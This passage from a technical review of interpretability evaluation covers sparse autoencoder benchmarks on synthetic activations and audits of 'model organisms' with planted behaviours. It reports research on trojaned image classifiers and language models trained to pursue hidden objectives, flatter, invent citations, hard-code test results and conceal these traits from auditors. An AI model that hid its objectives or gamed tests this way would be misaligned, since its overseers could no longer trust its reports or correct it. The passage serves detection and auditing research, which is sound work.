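Elhage and colleagues had found that networks with enough neurons learn this solution by themselves. The correct transcoder therefore has two features for each input, one for positive values and one for negative. On random sparse data, Olah's transcoder learned almost exactly these features.

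Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single input *p*, with the value 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The target layer doesn't treat *p* differently from any other input, but the transcoder learned an extra feature for it, of the form

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, the feature gives the right output on *p*, because p·x is 3 and the ReLU returns 1. It outputs zero on inputs with only one or two of the three values active. The transcoder's penalty on active features encourages this memorised solution, because it needs only one active feature for *p*, while the correct mechanism needs three. The ordinary features for the first three inputs also shifted so that they no longer responded to *p*.

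Changing the input slightly reveals the error, which comparing outputs on the training data would not. If the first value of *p* rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first output of the real layer should rise. With the memorised feature in the example, p·x rises to 3.1 and all three outputs rise to 1.1. To correct this, Olah penalised differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes with a small change in each input. The memorised feature disappeared, though the features for the first three inputs remained slightly off.

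Olah describes the work as very preliminary and points out that a transcoder might learn to manipulate its Jacobian. Matching the layer's Jacobian exactly may also be the wrong goal for a language model. If a feature is spread over several neurons that also serve other features, the layer's Jacobian will contain small traces of those other features, which a good explanation should leave out.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in networks with several layers. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature found in one layer contribute directly to the predicted outputs of later layers. On a toy model that computes true-or-false functions through a known series of steps, such transcoders could replace the steps with a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behaviour. Olah had noted that an ordinary transcoder is limited in how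 it can go wrong, because it must reproduce each layer's output in one step from that layer's input. Cross-layer connections relax that limit because the prediction for a late layer can use features from much earlier layers and skip the intermediate steps.

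## Artificial activations with known feature directions

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without using a network. They choose a list of feature directions and add up random sparse combinations of them to make vectors that stand in for a network's activations. Then they train the SAE on the vectors alone and check whether it has found the directions. They know every direction exactly and how strongly each feature is present in each vector, whereas with trained toy models they must work out some of the correct answers themselves. Because the vectors are not part of any computation, these tests only suit tools that look for features.

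### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *a* into a longer list of numbers *f*, called latents, most of which are zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the latents:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, that sets many of the latents to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. If latent 12 has the value 5, latent 80 has the value 4 and the rest are zero, then â is 5 times column 12 plus 4 times column 80, plus the constant b_dec.

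Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λS + αL_aux,

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S is a penalty on active latents, and L_aux is an optional term that helps to revive latents that have stopped responding to any input. The average number of active latents per input is called L0. The loss does not compare the dictionary with the true features, because in a real network nobody knows them. Researchers hope that a dictionary that can rebuild activations from only a few directions at a time will consist of the true ones.

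The main variants differ in how they keep the number of active latents low:

- The standard SAE uses ReLU and penalises the sum of the latents' values, called the L1 penalty.
- TopK keeps the *k* highest latents on every input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* per input across a batch, so some inputs get more than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero below it.
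- Matryoshka SAEs also have to reconstruct the activation from only the first part of the dictionary, for example the first 128 latents, then the first 512, and so on. This encourages them to put common, general features first.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs have no separate encoder. They find the dictionary direction with the largest projection onto the activation, subtract that projection, and repeat the search on the remainder *k* times.

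### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

Researchers had long tried out new SAEs on artificial data, but usually on small datasets that each group made for itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a standard, larger dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each activation is

a = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + … + c_N d_N + b,

where d_i is the direction of feature *i*, with length 1, c_i is its strength, and *b* is a small constant vector. About 34 of the 16,384 strengths are nonzero in an average activation.

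The generator draws one normally distributed number per feature to decide which features are active. Feature *i* is active if its number exceeds a threshold chosen so that this happens with probability p_i. A feature that is active 40% of the time has a threshold of 0.25, and one that is active 0.05% of the time has a threshold of 3.29. The numbers are correlated, so some features tend to be active together. The probabilities p_i follow a Zipf distribution, so a few features are common and most are rare. Each active feature gets a random strength, typically between 4 and 5.

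Most of the features also belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the lowest level has four children, which gives 85 features per tree and 10,880 in total. A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one of a parent's four children can be active at a time. For example, "golden retriever" requires "dog" and rules out "poodle".

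The generator picks random directions, then adjusts them slightly to reduce their overlap. On average, each feature's direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest other direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in the language model Gemma-2-2b would overlap about as much. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how correlated they are, so these settings are guesses.

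### Two scores for recovered features

The first score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which despite its name is an average of cosines. It pairs each dictionary direction w_j with a different true direction d_i, choosing the pairs that give the highest total, and averages over them:

MCC = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ |w_j · d_i|

The other score, F1, measures whether latents are active on the right inputs. It treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it in direction. Precision and recall here count inputs instead of connections, and F1 combines the two:

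F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark averages F1 over latents, so features without a latent do not lower the score. Many features have no latent, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents. They argue that SAEs for language models also always have too few latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAE metrics, assumes that an SAE of this width learns roughly the 4,096 most common features.

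A separate score, explained variance, measures how well an SAE reconstructs the activations. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation.

### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, at several values of L0 and with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs scored similarly on all three measures. The best F1 was about 0.88. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, so no value of L0 gave a nearly perfect detector.

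Good reconstruction and good recovery can conflict when features form a hierarchy. If an activation contains both "dog" and "golden retriever", correct recovery requires two active latents. An SAE can use only one by adding the dog direction to its golden-retriever latent and leaving its dog latent at zero. The reconstruction is just as good, but the dog latent misses every golden retriever. A Matryoshka SAE has less opportunity to do this. If the dog latent is among its first 128 latents and the golden-retriever latent is not, those 128 have to represent the dog by themselves.

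However, the benchmark may suit Matryoshka SAEs particularly well, because their first group had 128 latents and the data have 128 trees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same ranking with a deeper hierarchy, but those data also had 128 trees, so the match may still have helped. The ranking also held in most of their other variations. One exception was data with widely varying feature strengths, on which the standard SAE had the best MCC for reasons they could not explain.

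For comparison, they trained supervised linear probes, which learn to detect a feature from labelled examples. Probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.968, for an F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect these features, and a weighted sum is nearly enough to extract it. Because the probes had labels, which an SAE does not get, this result does not show that unsupervised training could do as well.

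Later work closed most of this gap. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 work on the benchmark with occasional suggestions, and Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Its changes included starting with more active latents and reducing their number during training, and correcting the encoder's first guess once, using the part of the activation that guess failed to reconstruct. A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 from removing active latents that did not help reconstruction, so the linear probes' score was not an upper limit.

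Chanin suspects that some of this improvement is specific to the one dataset on which Claude tested its ideas, and had not confirmed any gain on language models. Still, the higher scores support the original paper's argument that the SAEs were at fault. The features in these data are directions, so a low score can't be due to features taking some other form.

### Why MCC stays below 1

The same argument is weaker for MCC, because part of the shortfall comes from the number of latents. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 columns on the true feature strengths, which amounts to a perfect encoder, and it reached an MCC of only about 0.87.

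The hierarchy shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature always appears together with exactly one of its four children, each equally often, and that all five directions are at right angles and all strengths are 1. If the SAE has a latent for the parent but none for the children, the decoder direction with the lowest squared error is the average of what it has to reconstruct:

w = d_parent + ¼(d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4)

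The latent's cosine with the parent's direction is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. The latent can activate on exactly the right inputs, with an F1 of 1, and still point in a slightly wrong direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this mixing as the problem that new SAEs should solve, not as a flaw in the benchmark. That is reasonable if SAEs for language models will always be too narrow, but it means the realistic target for MCC under the usual loss is nearer 0.87 than 1.

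### Matching Pursuit and superposition

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features the same, which increases the overlap between features. With fewer dimensions, most SAEs reconstructed less of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed more, but their MCC and F1 fell. On a language model, where only the reconstruction would be visible, the Matching Pursuit result would have looked like an improvement.

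A rough calculation suggests how a poor dictionary can reconstruct activations well. In this calculation, Matching Pursuit rebuilds an activation from 25 of 4,096 random directions that are unrelated to the true features. In 768 dimensions, the best single direction removes less than 2% of the activation's squared length, and 25 steps remove about 30%. In 256 dimensions, the best direction removes about 5%, and 25 steps remove around 70%. With fewer dimensions, a thorough search is more likely to find a combination that fits, whether or not it contains the right features.

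Replacing an SAE's simple encoder with a repeated search can improve feature recovery, but not always. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with BeFOND, a procedure that repeatedly updates its estimate of the probability that each feature is present. On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND recovered features better than SAEs with one-step encoders, and its advantage grew with superposition. Chanin, who also co-wrote this paper, found that with a different method, more than about three rounds of correction made features worse while improving reconstruction.

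BeFOND lets overlapping features compete. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the grass is as wet as before. They prove that an encoder that takes one weighted sum of the activation for each latent cannot in general compute such probabilities exactly. The supervised probes, which also use a single weighted sum, come close on SynthSAEBench at the usual 768 dimensions.

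A better search may also help little if the dictionary is bad. In experiments cited by Vafaii and colleagues, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's learned dictionary and replaced only its encoder with an iterative search, which did not close the gap in recovering features. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns, including a correction that lets it learn rare features as fast as common ones.

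### Good reconstruction with almost no true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got much worse results on a simpler dataset. It has 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with no correlation or hierarchy, and about 20 features are active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

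In one version of the data, every feature is active with the same probability, 0.625%. In the other, the probabilities range from about 6% down to about one in 300,000.

| | Features recovered, equal probabilities | Features recovered, unequal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

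With equal probabilities, the three types that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal probabilities, all four types explained about 71%, even though TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others.

When some features were active more often than others, the SAEs found almost only the most common ones. Missing the rest adds little to the reconstruction loss, because rare features account for little of the activity. The distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used implies that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 23% for about 90%.

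Rarity cannot explain the failures that occurred when features had equal probabilities. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success in that setting to its stricter limit on each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also suspect that the success is limited to the simplified data, because TopK showed no comparable advantage on language-model activations. That comparison is weak evidence, since they argue in the same paper that the metrics available for language models cannot establish whether an SAE has found the true features.

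### Why the two studies differ

An SAE that scores well on SynthSAEBench has a much easier task in one respect, because its features overlap less. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives a rough idea of how much easier. It studies how many measurements are needed to recover a list of *N* numbers of which only *k* are nonzero. As Elhage and colleagues noted for their toy models, the required number of dimensions grows in proportion to *k* ln(*N*/*k*). Neither SAE study makes the following calculation, and it is correct only up to a constant factor:

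| | SynthSAEBench | *Sanity Checks* |
|---|---|---|
| Features, *N* | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Active at once, *k* | 34 | 20 |
| *k* ln(*N*/*k*) | 210 | 101 |
| Dimensions available | 768 | 100 |
| Dimensions ÷ estimate | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Average cosine with the nearest other feature | 0.15 | 0.37 |

By this estimate, the *Sanity Checks* data are near the limit of what any method could recover, while SynthSAEBench is well within it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses the same formula and warns that the true threshold may differ from 1.0 by a constant factor.

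SAEs probably need more dimensions than the formula suggests. *The Persian Rug* (2024) notes that the optimisation methods of compressed sensing can recover sparse data exactly, whereas a single linear step followed by a ReLU always leaves some error. The recovery results also usually assume that the directions are known, but an SAE has to learn them, as *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) emphasises. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) proves that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log *N* is also enough to read features with a linear step on a given input, but the constant depends on how much error one accepts.

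To estimate the effect on a one-step encoder, suppose it already has the true directions, all active features have strength 1, and it reads each feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. An absent feature should give 0, but interference from the *k* active features adds a random error of typical size √(*k*/dimensions), which is 0.21 for SynthSAEBench and 0.45 for the *Sanity Checks* data. In the *Sanity Checks* data, about 40 absent features would then read 1 or more on an average input, twice the number of active features. In SynthSAEBench, only about one input in 60 would have an absent feature that reads this high. A trained encoder can do better than plain projection, but its task is much harder in the *Sanity Checks* data.

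Greater overlap also makes reconstruction a worse measure of whether a dictionary has recovered the true features. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, Matching Pursuit would account for around 90% of an activation's squared length in 20 steps, compared with about 30% in the earlier calculation for SynthSAEBench. An explained variance of 67% is therefore not evidence that the dictionary contains any true features.

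The overlap does not explain everything. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the equal-probability data, so the directions can be learned, even though the other three types failed to do so. The two studies also score recovery differently. The best MCC, which is an average cosine, was 0.78 in the original SynthSAEBench comparison. *Sanity Checks* uses a cut-off of 0.8, so it would count no features as recovered if every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.78.

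The most awkward evidence comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which takes the best match for each feature and averages these:

| | Explained variance, *k* = 20 | MMCS, *k* = 20 | Explained variance, *k* = 100 | MMCS, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
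| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last here, on data where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found them best. MMCS and MCC are not directly comparable, because MMCS lets several features share one dictionary direction, but this seems unlikely to explain the reversal. Differences in training are a more likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted their JumpReLU settings to suit artificial data and gave their Matryoshka SAEs a new auxiliary loss to revive inactive latents, while Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own experiments. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as confirmation of their findings and do not discuss the disagreement. Plain TopK, which did best in all their synthetic tests, was not among the five types in the original SynthSAEBench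 comparison.

A low score on artificial activations can therefore reflect the data, the type of SAE or its training, and the two studies do not separate these causes well. Theory cannot yet settle the matter either. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), when there are more features than dimensions, guarantees that a method will find the true features have to be checked separately for each kind of data and each method.

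### Activation outliers and dead features

Artificial data are more informative when researchers change one property at a time and predict the result beforehand. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) did this to find out why some SAEs have many dead latents, which no input activates. They had found that, with the same settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2 but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

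They suspected activation outliers, meaning dimensions whose values are large and nearly the same on every input. A latent's value before the nonlinear function is the projection of the activation *x* onto the latent's encoder direction *w*. With *μ* as the average activation, this splits into two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Only the second part depends on the input's content. If *μ* is large and *w* points away from it, the first part is so negative that no input can raise the total above zero. The ReLU then always returns zero, so the latent is dead before training begins.

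Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. For random encoder directions, both parts are approximately normal, and their typical sizes have the ratio γ. Among 100,000 inputs, the second part rarely exceeds 4.26 standard deviations. A latent is therefore dead if its first part is more negative than that, which has the probability

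P(dead) = Φ(−4.26/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives almost no dead latents when γ = 1, about 20% when γ = 5 and 42% when γ = 20. It can never exceed 50%, because half of all random directions point towards the mean. In a TopK SAE, more latents die because the ones that point most directly towards the mean take the *k* places on every input. With 5 places and 100 latents, this can leave up to 95% dead.

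The formula was tested on activations generated from 100 random feature directions in 50 dimensions, with exactly 5 features active at a time and a constant added to one dimension. The share of dead latents rose steadily with γ and closely followed the predicted curve.

Training revives dead latents slowly, especially those whose values are always negative. Latents that are dead because larger ones fill the *k* places recover fairly quickly, as training shrinks those larger values. Latents with always-negative values can't recover until the bias b_dec learns the average activation. At γ = 20, b_dec had covered only about 90% of the distance after two million training steps, and at γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead by then.

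The remedy is to set the bias to the average activation from the start. At γ = 40, this raised the MMCS from 0.38 to 0.97. A hundred random directions in 50 dimensions would score about 0.35, so the SAE without the remedy had learned almost nothing about the features. Superposition did not cause the low score, since *k* ln(*N*/*k*) is only about 15 for these data, well below the 50 dimensions available. SynthSAEBench also adds a constant vector, but its length is only 0.5, compared with about 28 for a typical activation, so the benchmark does not test how SAEs perform with a large offset.

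Simon and colleagues then checked the explanation on real networks. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ correlated strongly with the share of latents that were dead at the start. Subtracting the average reduced that share from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and made little difference on GPT-2, where γ is low. On Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 73% of latents were still dead at the start after the subtraction. In that model, 4 of the 4,096 principal directions contain 99% of the variance, so the few latents that line up with them outcompete the others on every input. The artificial data could not have revealed this second cause because they varied only the offset.

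## Behaviours planted in otherwise ordinary networks

Researchers can also fine-tune an ordinarily trained network, which means training it a little further on data chosen to make it behave in a particular way. The result is often called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. For example, a language model might learn to flatter its users, or an image classifier to label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada. The researchers know the behaviour they planted but not which components produce it, because gradient descent determined that. They therefore cannot check a tool's list of connections against a known answer, as they could with a prescribed circuit. Instead, they test whether a tool, or a person or language model using it, can name the planted behaviour or its trigger.

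This kind of answer is harder to grade. "The model is biased about food" is partly right for a model that prefers Italian dishes, so graders must decide how much detail to require. Recent studies have a language model that knows the answer do the grading. The answer key may also be incomplete. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, acknowledge that their models may have had other odd behaviours before the intended ones were planted, and an auditor who reports one of these gets no credit. An auditor may find the planted behaviour just by chatting with the model, so a tool's success rate means little unless it is compared with the same auditor's rate without the tool.

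Zhong and colleagues (2026) get closer to a full answer key in *Pando* by planting decision rules. Each model reads a record with ten named fields and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, according to a small decision tree. Because the researchers know which fields the rule uses, they can check whether a tool's scores pick out those fields, as well as whether an auditor can predict the model's decisions.

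### Trojans in an image classifier

An early test of this kind used trojans, which are planted links between a trigger in the input and a wrong output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, fine-tuned an image classifier on data in which a small share of the images had a trigger and a false label. They planted 12 trojans of three types:

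| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | Smiley emoji → bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in some texture | Elephant skin → ice cream | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | Fork → cicada | 31–43% |

The first tests covered 16 attribution methods that mark pixels. The images already contained the trigger, so the methods only had to highlight it, but most still struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

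The other nine tools, two of them new, worked without such images. They generate or search for image features that push the classifier towards a given output. Casper and colleagues showed the results to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 for all nine tools together, and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With any single tool, people averaged no more than 50% correct. People who saw the results of all nine did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

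Picking from eight options is also much easier than naming a trigger unaided, so these rates probably overstate how useful the tools would be to someone who didn't know what to look for. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations and may be easier to find than real faults. Even so, none of the nine tools helped people find the style trojans, which worked about as reliably as the patch trojans.

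### A language model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues brought this kind of test to language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to favour whatever is rated highly by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, and according to Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

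That is one of the better-known successes for sparse autoencoders, but four teams and one model are too few to compare tools. The audit is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot audit the model again. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with language-model agents, which can begin each audit without knowing the answer, but the audits still used the same model.

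### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the agent approach to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, one version of the model learned from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and another from synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained separate copies of each version, using two different methods, not to reveal the behaviour when asked, which made four models per behaviour.

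The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three most useful tools did not look inside the model at all. They had a second language model write many varied prompts, ran the target on all of them and returned the results. Success rates with these tools were between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, did less well, and their value depended on how the model had been trained. The table shows how the average success rate changed when the agent had one of five white-box tools as well as chat:

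| Behaviour planted through | Weaker training against revealing it | Stronger training against revealing it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included ones for AI governance and criticism of government. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder returned features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent did not follow these up and instead asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

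A tool can return relevant evidence that the agent doesn't use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. A low success rate in *AuditBench* can therefore result from the agent rather than the tool. A tool can also lower the success rate by distracting the agent. One that steers the model towards honesty lowered it to 22.3%, because the steered model often reported faults it did not have.

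The agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but in 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with the stronger kind. Part of this gap is unrelated to the models' internals, because document-trained models revealed their behaviour more readily when asked, and the most effective tool had them continue raw text, the format they were trained on.

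### Readable traces on unrelated text

The white-box results raise the question of whether planting leaves marks that a naturally acquired behaviour would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found strong marks with a very simple method. They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text, unrelated to the planted behaviour, and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions *j*, they averaged the difference:

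δ̄_j = average over passages of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

Anything that varies from passage to passage tends to cancel out in the average, which leaves whatever fine-tuning added to every input alike.

They converted δ̄ into words, mainly with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt that repeats words and records which word the model produces next. They also steered the model by adding a multiple of δ̄ to its activations while it wrote. Fine-tuning on only number sequences had given one of their models a preference for cats. For this model, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

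They tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six were players of a guessing game with a secret word, and the last was the cat model. On average for each type of behaviour and base model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5 and had another language model grade its description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required the broad topic, and higher grades required details:

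| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

An agent that never questioned the model thus did far better than one that asked 50 questions. For five sets of false facts, Minder and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before any chat training. This difference included everything the model had learned in becoming a chatbot, yet the agent's grades did not fall significantly. Chat training by itself left few or no readable traces, which suggests that the traces come from the narrowness of the fine-tuning data and not from fine-tuning in general.

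### The proposed cause and remedy

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake baking" whatever the input. The training data has no documents on other topics that would penalise this. *narrow finetuning is different*, a post by Alex Cloud and Stewy Slocum (2025), makes the more general point that most of a model's behaviour lies outside a narrow data set and so does not affect the loss.

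They tested this explanation by removing the trace. At every position, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h_new = P h_before + (I − P) h_after, with P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

For example, suppose δ̄ points along the first of two dimensions. If the original activation is (1, 2) and the fine-tuned one is (4, 3), the new activation is (1, 3). If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. All three models tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing activations along other directions was also disruptive, so its result on ordinary text is weak evidence either way.

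One proposed remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts reduced the traces considerably, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. However, the models also absorbed the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model lost some of its belief in the facts. Training on fewer documents similarly weakened both the traces and the belief. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from more natural training and how much from the planted behaviour being weaker.

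### The same behaviour at the same strength

Szablewski and colleagues separated these two explanations by adjusting the learning rate and amount of data until differently trained models showed a behaviour about equally often. They planted three harmless quirks in two models of about a billion parameters: false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained on documents, demonstrations or pairs of preferred and rejected responses (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For a seventh variant, they reran the model's original DPO stage with part of its data altered, so that the model learned the quirk along with the rest of its training.

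Readability still varied widely. The ranking of the training methods also changed across quirks and between the two base models, so *AuditBench*'s finding that documents are easier than demonstrations may not hold generally. *AuditBench* did not match its versions for strength of behaviour. The training data for its demonstration-trained models also included one ordinary conversation for every demonstration, while Sheshadri and colleagues describe no such mixing for the documents, so the two versions differed in more than the form of the data.

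Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons on OLMo 2 1B, mixing made the oracle substantially less accurate in two, more accurate in two, and about equally accurate in four. The logit lens, which converts activations directly into words, is closer to what Minder and colleagues used. With this tool, mixing tended to reduce readability moderately, although many results were too weak to distinguish from noise. The two studies may therefore disagree partly because of the tools and partly because the behaviour was weaker in the earlier study's mixed models.

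The seventh variant is the best evidence that the usual ways of planting behaviours make them too easy to find. With activation oracles and steering, it was the least or second-least readable version of essentially every quirk on both base models, although its quirk was as strong as the others'. The logit lens gave one exception, the Italian-food quirk. The behaviour in this variant is still planted, but its training data are much more like an ordinary model's.

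A method that needs fewer resources made the quirks even harder to identify. Szablewski and colleagues trained a different base model on the planted models' answers, again matching the strength of the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases in these copies, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. The rate was only 5.6% for copies of models trained with DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual fine-tuning data are stylistically odd and leave their own trace in the model, whereas a copy learns from text in another model's normal style. They did not test this explanation separately.

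These tools all generally worked best when researchers could compare a model with a version from before the behaviour was planted, but an auditor of a commercial model often has no version without the suspected behaviour. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal, with or without a comparison, that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

### Damage that hides a behaviour

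Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to read by damaging the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models, which had been trained to answer with a single yes or no. These models scored 86% of the original model's mark on a test of chat quality, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original's. Wang, Bau and Wallace planted the same rules again with DPO, which repaired much of the damage. Where general knowledge and chat quality improved most, the logit lens also tended to become more useful for working out the rule. Zhong and colleagues had argued that tools which struggle in their simplified setting are unlikely to succeed on harder, real cases. That argument depends on planted rules being at least as readable as natural ones, which the damage makes less certain.

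Similarly, in 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk when the model had kept more of its general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Wang, Bau and Wallace then planted three biases of their own, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, in a model that answers medical questions. The relationship depended on the bias. For the race bias, models that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more to a white-box tool, with a correlation of 0.49. For the gender bias, models with better chat quality revealed less, with a correlation of −0.40. These results do not show that preserving a model's abilities makes a bias reliably easier or harder to find, though preserving them is sensible if the model is to stand in for a normal one.

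The medical models also show that narrow fine-tuning does not always leave the traces that Minder and colleagues found. Even without mixing, almost none of the words decoded from their activation differences were relevant to the planted bias. This may be because the models were trained on 2,000 examples per bias, while the earlier mixing experiments used 40,000 documents per set of false facts. It may also be because a quarter of the examples had no trigger and a normal answer, so representing the bias all the time would not have helped.

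These models therefore had no trace for chat data to remove, and mixing it in did some harm. In all six comparisons, it made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. With one chat data set, 11.1% of the reasoning texts contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing by default, while Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much chat data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Their advice differs because their models differed, and mixing is worth the harm only when there is a trace to remove.

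Wang, Bau and Wallace instead recommend averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

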